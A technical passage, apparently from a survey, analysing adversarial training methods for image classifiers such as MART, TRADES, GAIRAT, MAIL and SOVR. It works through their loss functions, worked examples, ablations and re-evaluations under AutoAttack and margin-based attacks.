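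With two classes, 1 minus the probability of the wrong class is q_y, so boosted cross-entropy is exactly twice ordinary cross-entropy. With more classes, it is between one and two times ordinary cross-entropy. The margin term also exactly doubles the downward push on the logit of the most probable wrong class. Much of the change therefore amounts to giving the label more weight relative to the consistency term.

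As in TRADES, KL(p||q) replaces the consistency indicator. This substitution weakens the argument for leaving correctly classified examples out of the penalty. The label and consistency indicators are identical on these examples, but cross-entropy and KL divergence have different gradients, so the KL penalty is no longer redundant. In the motivating experiment, the penalty also helped on correctly classified examples, though less than on misclassified ones.

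MART replaces the remaining indicator, 1[h(x) ≠ y], with the soft weight 1 − p_y. Wang and colleagues prefer this to a yes-or-no decision so that training can optimise the condition itself. When an example is misclassified, some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class's probability p_y is at most 0.5 and the weight is at least 0.5. A confident correct prediction gets a weight near zero.

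Between those extremes, the weight measures low confidence in the label, which corresponds only loosely to misclassification. For example, clean probabilities of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), with the true class first, give a correct prediction and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) give a wrong one, but both get a weight of 0.55. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a weight of nearly 0.9.

The full loss for one image is

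BCE(q, y) + β (1 − p_y) KL(p||q)

### One training step

For each batch, MART does the following:

1. It perturbs every image with ten-step PGD on ordinary cross-entropy, starting from uniform random noise and taking steps of a quarter of the budget.
2. It runs the model on the clean images to get p and on the perturbed copies to get q.
3. It computes the loss for each image and updates the model's weights.

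MART uses the same attack on correctly classified and misclassified examples, because a weaker attack helped neither group in the motivating experiment. The extra computation over plain adversarial training is one forward and backward pass on the clean images.

MART differs from TRADES in more than its weighting.

| | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss | Cross-entropy on the perturbed copy | Cross-entropy on the clean image | Boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed copy |
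| Consistency term | None | β KL(p\|\|q) | β (1 − p_y) KL(p\|\|q) |
| The attack raises | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |

Any of the differences in these rows could explain a difference in their results. MART also avoids the attack on the KL divergence, which Li and colleagues identified as the source of the unstable TRADES runs.

### The two examples again

Examples A and B from the section on TRADES show how the weighting works. A is misclassified, with p = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.85, 0.05). B is correctly classified, with p = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table uses β = 5 for both methods, the value in the main MART experiments.

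| | A, misclassified | B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES penalty | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| MART weight, 1 − p_y | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| MART penalty | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Cross-entropy on the perturbed copy | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed copy | 4.20 | 0.87 |
| MART total | 4.49 | 0.98 |

TRADES penalises B three times as much as A, whereas MART penalises A about two and a half times as much as B. Both penalties are lower under MART, by nine-tenths for B and by a fifth for A. At the same β, MART therefore gives misclassified examples a larger share of the consistency penalty but doesn't increase the penalty on any of them.

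The consistency term is also a small part of the total loss, about 6% on A and 12% on B. Boosted cross-entropy makes up the rest and is nearly five times as large on A as on B, so most of MART's emphasis on misclassified examples in these two cases comes from boosted cross-entropy.

The label loss also changes the prediction that training favours for the perturbed copy. With p fixed, the TRADES loss on A is lowest when q equals p, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7. The MART loss on A is lowest when q is about (0.44, 0.47, 0.10), where the wrong class is only slightly ahead of the correct one. Any improvement in p moves this minimum further towards the label. For B, the MART loss is lowest when q is about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which is more confident than the clean prediction.

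A mislabelled image gets the same treatment as A. If the model gives its wrong label a probability of 0.02 on the clean image, the weight is 0.98, close to the maximum. The consistency term therefore strongly favours keeping the model's own answer, which may be better than the label. But boosted cross-entropy also pushes the model towards the wrong label harder than ordinary cross-entropy does. Whether MART memorises more or fewer bad labels than plain adversarial training depends on which effect is stronger.

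### Do gradients pass through the weight?

The weight 1 − p_y depends on the model, so training can reduce the penalty either by bringing the two predictions together or by raising p_y. The second way works only if the code lets gradients flow through the weight, which a programmer could easily prevent with a stop-gradient.

The stated aim of optimising the condition implies that gradients should flow through the weight. They do in *Friendly Adversarial Training*, a code release that adapts MART to a training attack that stops early. Its loss function, marked as based on the repository of Wang and colleagues, subtracts the true class's probability on the clean example from 1.0000001 and multiplies the KL divergence by the result, without treating this weight as a constant. The function also adds a small constant inside the margin term's logarithm, which keeps that term below about 9.2 even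 when a wrong class has all the probability.

When gradients flow through the weight, it adds an upward push of β KL(p||q) p_y (1 − p_y) to the true class's clean logit. The next table compares this push with the others at β = 5. A plus sign means training raises the logit.

| Source of the push | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean image: KL divergence | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
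| A, clean image: weight | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| A, perturbed copy: boosted cross-entropy | +1.47 | −1.70 | +0.23 |
| A, perturbed copy: KL divergence | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| B, clean image: KL divergence | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| B, clean image: weight | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| B, perturbed copy: boosted cross-entropy | +0.66 | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| B, perturbed copy: KL divergence | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

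On B, the gradient through the weight slightly more than cancels the harm that the KL term does to the clean prediction. On A, where a correction is needed, it is much too weak. A little algebra gives the general rule. The combined push on the true class's clean logit is

β p_y (1 − p_y) [2 KL(p||q) − ln(p_y / q_y)]

which is positive only when the KL divergence exceeds half of ln(p_y/q_y). When the model is confident and correct, the true class accounts for most of the KL divergence, so the condition usually holds. When the model is confident and wrong, the true class contributes little and the condition easily fails. For A, the bracket is 0.14 − 0.69.

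MART has no label loss on clean images, so these are the only pushes that act on them directly, and on A they favour the wrong class. Any correction has to come from the perturbed copy, through the weights that the two images share. The upward push on the true class at the perturbed copy is about three times as strong as under TRADES at β = 6 (1.87 against 0.60). Given that strength, and because the two images look almost the same, it may well outweigh the push on the clean image in practice.

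### Removing and replacing parts of the loss

To see which parts of MART matter, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 and changed one thing at a time. They report the results as curves of PGD-20 accuracy over training.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the weight and keep the KL term | Lower robust accuracy throughout training |
| Remove the whole consistency term | Lower robust accuracy, with more overfitting after epoch 80 |
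| Use ordinary cross-entropy in place of the boosted version | Lower robust accuracy throughout training |
| Apply boosted cross-entropy to clean images | Lower robust accuracy, with severe overfitting late in training |
| Let the attack raise the KL divergence | No benefit |

The margin term clearly contributes, although it has little to do with misclassification. Comparing MART with TRADES therefore measures the combined effect of a better label loss and a different treatment of misclassified examples.

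The version with clean images probably fails because only the consistency term trains the network on perturbed copies, and that term fades as the network fits the clean images. As p_y approaches 1, the term's weight approaches zero, so at p_y = 0.99 a β of 6 acts like 0.06. MART therefore needs its label loss on perturbed copies partly to make up for the weakened consistency term.

Removing the weight is the most direct test of the central idea, but it both spreads the penalty more evenly and makes it larger on every image, ten times larger on one like B. The unweighted version may have done worse simply because β = 6 was too high for it. If the average weight during training were 0.4, for instance, the fair comparison would be an unweighted penalty with β = 2.4.

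Wang and colleagues also applied the weighted consistency term to random portions of the training set, while using boosted cross-entropy on the whole set. Robust accuracy rose steadily as the portion grew from none to half, three-quarters and all of the images. Because they picked the images at random, each portion contained correct and misclassified examples in about the usual proportions. The test shows that applying the term to more images helps, but an unweighted penalty that helped would probably have given the same result. Wang and colleagues nonetheless take it as confirmation that treating the two kinds of example differently helps.

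Finally, they varied β from 0.5 to 50 for both MART and TRADES. MART was more robust than TRADES across the range and less sensitive to the choice of β. The weight may partly explain this stability. At β = 50, an image with p_y = 0.9 has an effective β of only 5, so a very large β cannot overwhelm the label loss on confident correct examples as it can under TRADES. They did not include the unweighted version of MART in this test, though doing so could have settled the question about its β.

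### The original results

The main experiments compare MART with four other methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, MMA and dynamic adversarial training. MMA gives each correctly classified image its own perturbation budget. Dynamic adversarial training, which comes from the paper that introduced FOSC, controls how closely the training attack converges. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with the smaller network, at a budget of 8/255. Its last column is for a Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses PGD steps but tries to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class above that of the true class instead of raising cross-entropy.

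| Method | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.44% | 61.89% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| MMA | 84.76% | 62.08% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
| Dynamic | 83.33% | 62.47% | 49.40% | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 62.82% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 65.65% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

On CIFAR-10, MART beat TRADES by 5.3 points under PGD-20 and 6.6 under CW, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The differences were much smaller on MNIST. MART's PGD-20 accuracy there was 96.48%, against 95.27% for the next best method, and its clean accuracy was the lowest of the five methods at 98.74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger on CIFAR-10 because the dataset is harder and produces more misclassified examples during training. That fits their theory, but there was also far less room for improvement on MNIST.

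The clean and PGD-20 accuracies in the TRADES row match, to two decimal places, the figures that Zhang and colleagues published for a ResNet-18 at β = 4, so both numbers probably come from that earlier paper. If so, part of the 5.3-point lead could reflect different training settings. MART's run used a weight decay of 0.0035, more than seventeen times the value in the ablations, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* identifies weight decay as one cause of differences between implementations.

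The results for WideResNet-34-10 are more useful because they separate the best checkpoint from the last.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Best: PGD-20 | Best: PGD-100 | Best: CW | Last: PGD-20 | Last: PGD-100 | Last: CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 51.55% | 50.73% | 49.31% | 49.03% | 48.47% |
| Dynamic | 84.51% | 55.03% | 54.12% | 51.34% | 51.70% | 50.07% | 49.27% |
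| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 55.68% | 51.98% | 53.16% | 51.27% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.88% | 54.58% | 57.39% | 55.04% | 54.53% |

At the best checkpoint, MART's lead over TRADES shrinks to 2.2 points under PGD-20 and 2.6 under CW. A larger network misclassifies fewer training images, which could explain the smaller gain, but a stronger TRADES baseline could also explain it. Wang and colleagues built their code on the TRADES framework, and their best TRADES result under PGD-20 is within a quarter of a point of the original 56.61%.

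The plain baseline of 52.68% looks weak. Rice and colleagues later obtained 57.7% with early stopping, which is five points higher and less than one point below MART. The settings differ between the two papers, so this doesn't show that MART has no advantage, but the six-point gap in the table probably overstates it.

Under PGD-20, MART seems to suffer less from robust overfitting than the other methods. Its accuracy drops by only 1.2 points between the best and last checkpoints, while theirs drops by more than three. Under PGD-100, however, MART loses 2.8 points, slightly more than the 2.5 for plain adversarial training, though less than the 4.4 for TRADES. Its last checkpoint also loses 2.4 points when the attack goes from 20 to 100 steps, the largest such drop of the four methods. Twenty steps were evidently too few to find the perturbations this checkpoint was vulnerable to.

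### Checks for gradient masking

Wang and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that MART's robustness is real. First, PGD-20 fools the model more often than a one-step attack does, as expected. Second, attacks with access to the model's gradients are much stronger than attacks transferred from another network. The smaller MART model correctly classified 82.70% of images produced by attacking a separately trained ResNet-50 with PGD-20, compared with 55.57% under direct attack. Third, SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, did not reduce accuracy below the level PGD had reached.

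These checks would catch a severe case, like some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but would easily miss a mild one. The transferred images were so weak that MART's accuracy fell less than half a point from its clean accuracy of 83.07%, and plain adversarial training still scored 80.01% on them. A direct attack could overestimate MART's robustness by ten points and still lower its accuracy far more than these images did. The SPSA result has a similar limitation, because gradient-free attacks can greatly understate a weakness, as the tests of logit squeezing showed.

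The CW results are better evidence, since that attack uses a different loss and MART keeps its lead. However, MART's margin term trains the model to suppress the leading wrong class, the same class CW tries to raise, so MART may be unusually strong against this attack. Wang and colleagues released their trained models, which let other researchers run stronger attacks on them. In *Improve and Evaluate Robustness*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with each of the three main methods in one framework, and MART came first under ten-step PGD and last under AutoAttack.

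## MART and related methods under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues tested MART with PGD, the CW attack and several weaker attacks, but not with AutoAttack. Two later papers retrained MART alongside plain adversarial training and TRADES and ran AutoAttack on all three. MART was no longer ahead on CIFAR-10 but still had a small lead on CIFAR-100.

### AutoAttack results for MART

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures come from *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023). Both teams trained each model three times and averaged the results.

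| Dataset and network | Tested by | Plain | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Kanai | 48.0% | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Yang | 49.30% | 49.63% | 49.61% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Kanai | 51.9% | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Yang | 53.98% | 54.31% | 51.84% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Kanai | 45.6% | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Yang | 47.66% | 51.06% | 49.95% |
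| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Kanai | 23.7% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Yang | 28.66% | 29.07% | 29.68% |

On CIFAR-10, MART is one to two points behind plain adversarial training in three of the four comparisons and level in the other. On SVHN, it beats plain adversarial training but does worse than TRADES, so the benefit there may come from having any consistency term. CIFAR-100 is the only dataset on which MART has the best result in both papers, although its 0.2-point lead in the first paper is within the variation between runs. Models misclassify far more images on CIFAR-100 than on the other two datasets, which fits the reasoning behind MART.

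The stronger attack explains only part of the change. In the original paper, MART led plain adversarial training on the larger network by about six points under PGD-20. Yang and colleagues found a lead of 0.3 points under the same attack (57.84% against 57.50%), so a better baseline had removed most of MART's advantage even under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, MART fell behind.

MART also has lower clean accuracy than plain training, by about three to four points in all four of Kanai and colleagues' comparisons. In the one CIFAR-10 comparison where MART matched the other methods under AutoAttack, its clean accuracy was 74.87%, against 82.42% for plain training.

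MART's ranking also depends on training details. Yang and colleagues averaged each CIFAR model's weights over the later epochs to limit robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, this raised plain training's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.35% to 53.98% but lowered MART's from 50.95% to 48.94%, widening the gap from 0.4 to about 5 points. The 51.84% in the table comes from a run with a smaller weight decay, which suited MART better.

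Kanai and colleagues also attacked their models at budgets larger than the one used in training, and these results were more favourable to MART. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, MART scored 29.6% at 12/255 and 15% at 16/255, compared with 28.6% and 13.6% for plain adversarial training, though TRADES did better than both. On CIFAR-100, MART beat plain adversarial training and TRADES at both budgets.

### Gradient masking or a weakness to margin attacks

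Yang and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately on MART, using CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-34-10.

| Attack | What guides it | MART's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Gradient of cross-entropy | 56.30% |
| Auto-PGD on the difference-of-logits ratio | Gradient of a gap between logits | 51.87% |
| FAB | Gradients of gaps between logits | 51.28% |
| Square Attack | Random search, no gradients | 58.59% |

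(The FAB figure is below the 51.84% for AutoAttack as a whole, which is impossible for a single model, so the two probably come from different runs.)

The paper concludes that MART suffers from gradient masking. Its test is whether a model withstands PGD but fails against FAB, the difference-of-logits attack and Square Attack. MART fails against only FAB and the difference-of-logits attack, which both follow gradients. Square Attack, which uses random search, did worse than PGD. It should have done better if MART's gradients were zero or badly misleading.

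A more likely explanation is that MART's gradients are usable but maximising cross-entropy is a poor way to find its adversarial examples. When PGD raises cross-entropy, it pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. The attack concentrates on one wrong class if that class has nearly all of the wrong-class probability, but if several share it, the attack moves the image in a compromise direction and may not reach any of them. An attack on the logit margin, the gap between the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, targets a single class. MART's margin term lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class, which could spread probability more evenly across the wrong classes. None of these experiments tests that mechanism directly.

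Kanai and colleagues' results on ResNet-18 follow the same pattern. When the attack changed from 100-step PGD to CW, which targets the margin, accuracy fell 2.5 points for plain adversarial training (52.5% to 50.0%) and 5.3 points for MART (54.0% to 48.7%). MART's margin term therefore doesn't seem to give it special protection against CW, even though MART led under that attack in the original paper. Under the gradient-free SPSA attack, MART's accuracy was 54.2%, no lower than under PGD.

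MART still shows some sign of mild masking. In Croce and Hein's tests, random search left the plain model's accuracy eight points higher than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy did. The difference was only 2.3 points for MART, so cross-entropy gradients are less useful than normal against it. Whether this counts as masking depends partly on the definition. PGD-20 overstated MART's robustness by 6.0 points in Yang and colleagues' main test, compared with 3.5 for plain training and 2.5 for TRADES.

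A broader survey also suggests that the problem is moderate. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD with several losses on 19 published models. One of them, almost certainly a MART model trained with extra images, scored 61.82% with cross-entropy and 58.23% with the CW loss. The early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues scored 56.89% and 55.36%, respectively. Schwinn and colleagues identified four models with abnormal outputs or gradients, on which ordinary PGD was wrong by more than seven points. The probable MART model was not one of them.

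### GAIRAT and MAIL

MART changes the weight of the consistency term. Two related methods change the weight of the label loss instead, which has a much larger effect on training.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT. The paper starts from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit every perturbed training image, and argues that they should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify it. The cross-entropy on the perturbed copy then gets the weight

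w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

where K is the maximum number of steps, normally ten, and λ is a setting. The trainer divides the weights by their total in each batch. A misclassified example has κ = 0, since it needs no attack, and so gets the largest weight.

With λ = 0, the value in the main experiments, the weight is 0.99995 at κ = 0, 0.5 at κ = 5 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. A misclassified example therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one that is still classified correctly after all ten steps. GAIRAT uses equal weights for the first half of training, because the distances mean little before the model has learned the classes. After that, it in effect drops the easiest images.

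GAIRAT's first reported accuracy under PGD-20 was 57.81%, against 51.96% for plain adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a network close to WideResNet-34-10. It lost only 1.2 points of clean accuracy. In the same paper, replacing 1 − p_y in MART's consistency term with GAIRAT's weight made little difference. This suggests that the weighting of the consistency term matters less than the weighting of the label loss, though the test used only PGD-20.

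In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that GAIRAT did worse than plain training under the CW attack, and attributed this to the step count. In one of their examples, ordinary PGD stalled after 14 steps and still had not fooled the model after 50, so the image looked very safe. But a version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model at step 15. The count also takes only a few values, so the images with the maximum count include both safe and vulnerable ones.

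Their method, MAIL, measures closeness by a margin between probabilities. In one version this is m = q_y − max q_k, with the maximum over the wrong classes, and another version uses p in place of q. The weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(m − c)))

where c sets the margin at which the weight falls to a half and γ sets how sharply it falls. Take γ = 10 and c = 0.5, the values Kanai and colleagues used. The misclassified example A from earlier, with q = (0.1, 0.85, 0.05), has a margin of −0.75 and a weight of almost exactly 1. The correct example B, with q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), has a margin of 0.3 and a weight of 0.88. An easy image with q = (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) gets 0.016. MAIL barely separates misclassified examples from others near the boundary, and its main effect is to discount the easy images.

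MAIL avoids GAIRAT's reliance on step counts but is barely more robust. Kanai and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 39.6% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 37.7% for GAIRAT. MAIL was still more than eight points below plain adversarial training, which suggests that the step count is not the main problem. They tested the version that reweights cross-entropy, and the versions that Wang, Liu and colleagues combined with TRADES and MART might behave differently.

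### The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, exposed GAIRAT's weakness with a small change to PGD. They multiplied the model's logits by ten before computing the loss that guides the attack, which affects the search for a perturbation but not the model's decisions. A model they retrained with the published code had 43.89% accuracy under the modified PGD-20, compared with the 53.76% that the GAIRAT paper had reported under PGD-20 for its last checkpoint. Simply running PGD for longer, with 200 small steps, hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

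Scaling the logits had the opposite effect on plain adversarial training, which was least robust when they were unscaled. This is the usual result, since larger logits tend to weaken the gradient. Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling restores a gradient that GAIRAT's training had weakened.

The direction of the gradient probably also matters. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0 and three wrong classes have logits of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient weights the wrong classes in shares of 39%, 32% and 29%. Multiplying the logits by ten changes these shares to 84%, 11% and 4%. The scaled attack therefore behaves much like a margin attack, mostly raising the logit of the nearest wrong class. This would explain why it lowers GAIRAT's accuracy to about the same level as CW does.

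Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack but expected GAIRAT to be vulnerable to it, which Yang and colleagues later confirmed. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, GAIRAT's accuracy was 67.27% under PGD-20, nearly ten points above plain training, but 46.41% under AutoAttack, 7.6 points below plain training. Square Attack, a random search, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 55.19% on its own, 12 points lower than PGD-20 did, so the case for gradient masking is much stronger for GAIRAT than for MART.

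The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method's accuracy falls to around 40% under CW. It attributes this to a mismatch between CW and the PGD attack used in training, and argues that training against one attack can't be expected to protect against every other. But plain adversarial training has the same mismatch, and in Kanai and colleagues' tests its accuracy was only 2.5 points lower under CW than under PGD, compared with 22 points lower for GAIRAT.

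The paper also describes a version trained on both CW and PGD perturbations, with 500,000 extra images. It scored 59.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for the method it extended. Training on both attacks seems to have removed the weakness, but the weighting then brought almost no gain.

### Small margins on easy images

Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the logit margins. An attacker has to close the gap between the true class and some other class, so a wide gap helps if the logits do not change too quickly with the input. Suppose the logit of class k can change by at most L_k times the size of the perturbation. The model is then certain to withstand every perturbation within the budget ε if the margin on the clean image is at least

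(L_y + L_max) ε

where L_max is the largest of these constants over all classes. If the two constants add up to 100, for example, a budget of 8/255 can close a gap of at most about 3.1. An image with a margin of 4 is safe, and one with a margin of 2 may not be.

They then plotted the margins on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. Plain adversarial training produced two peaks, one for easy images with wide margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. GAIRAT and MAIL each produced a single sharp peak near zero. Their reweighting did not widen the margins of the hard images, and it narrowed those of the easy ones.

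Kanai and colleagues used λ = 3 for GAIRAT, which is milder than the original setting but still gives an image a weight of only 0.018 if the model classifies it correctly through all ten steps of the training attack. Training therefore does very little to widen the margin on an image once the model can just resist that attack, so a slightly better attack can fool the model.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18. The margins are averages over perturbed training images at the end of training. The last two methods are explained below.

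| Method | PGD-100 | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% | 3.66 |
| MART | 54.0% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 3.46 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% | 0.26 |
| MAIL | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% | 0.03 |
| Entropy-weighted | 52.3% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 48.2% | 2.25 |
| SOVR | 50.9% | 51.5% | 57.7% | 49.4% | 4.34 |

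The explanation fits GAIRAT and MAIL well but fits MART less well, because MART keeps the full label loss on easy images and its average margin is close to that of plain training. Entropy-weighted training has a much smaller average margin than MART but is more robust. Averages can hide differences between groups of images. The margins also come from the last epoch, while the accuracies come from the checkpoint that did best under PGD.

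Scaling up the logits also increases the margins without changing the model's decisions. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each margin with the gradients of the logits, which they used in place of the constants L_k because those are hard to compute for a deep network. Methods that left more images potentially vulnerable by this measure tended to have lower AutoAttack accuracy. But the gradient at one point can be far smaller than L_k, so an image that passes this check may still be vulnerable.

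*Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2021) instead bases each example's weight on the entropy of the model's prediction, so that uncertain predictions count for more. For the perturbed copies, the entropy is about 0.52 for example A, a confident mistake, and 0.90 for example B, an uncertain correct answer, so A gets less extra weight than B. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to A.

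The entropy weight is also added to the ordinary weight of 1, so every image counts at least as much as it would in plain training. That may be why the method avoids the collapse seen in GAIRAT and MAIL. In Kanai and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, the method scored two points higher than plain training on SVHN and was within 0.3 points of plain training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### The one-vs-the-rest loss

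To widen the margins of hard images without neglecting easy ones, Kanai and colleagues changed the loss itself. The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

OVR = ln(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ ln(1 + exp(z_k)), summed over the wrong classes k

The one-vs-the-rest loss is small only when the true class's logit is well above zero and every other logit is well below zero, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. The cat picture from the first section has logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Its cross-entropy is 0.36, but its one-vs-the-rest loss is 1.92 because neither wrong class has a negative logit.

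Their method, SOVR, ranks the perturbed images in each batch by logit margin, applies the one-vs-the-rest loss to those with the smallest margins, and keeps cross-entropy for the others. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first group is 40% of the batch and its loss has a weight of 0.4. Misclassified examples will usually be in this group, along with many images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

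According to a theorem in the paper, the one-vs-the-rest loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large as cross-entropy does. The proof is for a single image and leaves out the network. All the logits start at zero, and each moves freely in the direction that lowers the loss. Under cross-entropy with weight w and K classes, a large margin m grows at a rate of about wK exp(−m), so after time t it is roughly ln(wKt). Under the one-vs-the-rest loss, the true logit rises to about ln(wt) and each wrong logit falls to about −ln(wt), so the margin is about 2 ln(wt).

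This also shows why reweighting cross-entropy helps so little on hard images. Multiplying the weight by ten adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the eventual margin, whereas changing the loss doubles the rate at which the margin grows. The doubling holds only in the limit of very long training, and with 100 classes, cross-entropy gives the larger margin at first. In a real network, an update for one image also changes the logits of all the others.

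Even so, the prediction was fairly accurate. When Kanai and colleagues trained networks with one loss or the other on every image, the ratio of average margins was 1.87 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 1.78 with WideResNet-34-10, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100. Under SOVR, the gradients of the logits stayed close to those of plain training, which matters because a larger margin would mean little if the gradients had grown with it.

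The gains under AutoAttack were modest. SOVR beat plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points with ResNet-18 and 1.2 with WideResNet-34-10, on SVHN by 2.9 and on CIFAR-100 by 0.6. Overall, it was about level with TRADES. Replacing the cross-entropy term in TRADES with SOVR gave the best result on all three datasets, 0.4 to 1.4 points above ordinary TRADES. SOVR is the most robust of the six methods in the table above, but a comparison based on PGD-100 alone would have ranked it last.

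Applying the one-vs-the-rest loss to every image widened the margins further but caused more overfitting, and AutoAttack accuracy was highest when the loss covered 40% of each batch. Extra emphasis on hard images can therefore help when easy images keep their full label loss. Kanai and colleagues searched for the best group size and weight for SOVR but took the loss settings of GAIRAT and MAIL from the published code. Tuning may therefore explain some of SOVR's lead of about ten points over those methods, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

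## Other ways to treat misclassified examples

MART shifts the consistency penalty towards misclassified examples. Yang and colleagues derived a bound on robust error that instead suggests applying the penalty mainly to images that the model classifies correctly. Other researchers kept the usual label loss but weakened or removed the adversarial perturbations on misclassified examples.

### Two bounds on robust error

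The argument starts from the split in the TRADES paper, where robust error is natural error plus boundary error. Let x̂ be a copy of the image x within the budget that changes the model's prediction, if there is one. The split then becomes

robust error = average of { 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)] · 1[h(x) = y] }

Boundary error excludes misclassified examples, so the last factor is zero for them and the consistency indicator has no effect. MART's risk has 1[h(x) ≠ y] in the same place, so the indicator counts only for misclassified examples.

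Yang and colleagues prove two inequalities that replace this factor with something based on the model's probabilities:

robust error ≤ average of { 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)] · 1[q_y < 1/2] }

robust error ≤ average of { 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 2 · 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)] · p_y }

Both proofs show that every boundary error adds at least 1 to the second term. In a boundary error, the model classifies x correctly but misclassifies x̂. Some wrong class is then at least as probable as the true one on x̂, so q_y is below 1/2 (ignoring exact ties), which proves the q_y bound. The proof of the p_y bound assumes that p_y is above 1/2 whenever the model classifies x correctly, so 2p_y is greater than 1.

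That assumption holds only for two classes. With three, p = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) is a correct prediction if the first class is the true one, but 2p_y is only 0.8. Replacing the 2 with the number of classes, K, fixes the bound, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/K. This changes only a constant, which β would absorb in training anyway, so the bound still supports putting more weight on correct predictions.

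### Do the bounds count against MART?

Yang and colleagues describe the p_y weight as completely opposite to MART's and say MART lacks a comparable theoretical justification. The table compares the risks for a single image before any smoothing.

| Clean prediction | Prediction on the perturbed copy | Robust error | q_y bound | MART's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
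| Wrong | Same wrong class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Different wrong class | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | 1, or 2 if q_y < 1/2 | 1 |

MART's risk is also an upper bound on the robust error, and it nearly matches the q_y bound, which Yang and colleagues used for their main method. Being an upper bound therefore doesn't determine whether the weight should be higher or lower for misclassified examples.

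The direction depends on which images the label loss covers. If it covers only clean images, as in TRADES, the consistency term has to keep correct predictions from changing under attack. Misclassified examples count towards robust error whether or not their predictions change, so the term isn't needed for them. MART's label loss covers perturbed copies, so it already accounts for all of robust error. Its consistency term is an addition, and only experiments can show where it helps.

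### The ARoW and CoW losses

The q_y bound leads to Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization, or ARoW, and the p_y bound to Confidence Weighted Regularization, or CoW. Their losses for one image are

ARoW: LS(p, y) + 2β (1 − q_y) KL(p||q)

CoW: LS(p, y) + 2β p_y KL(p||q)

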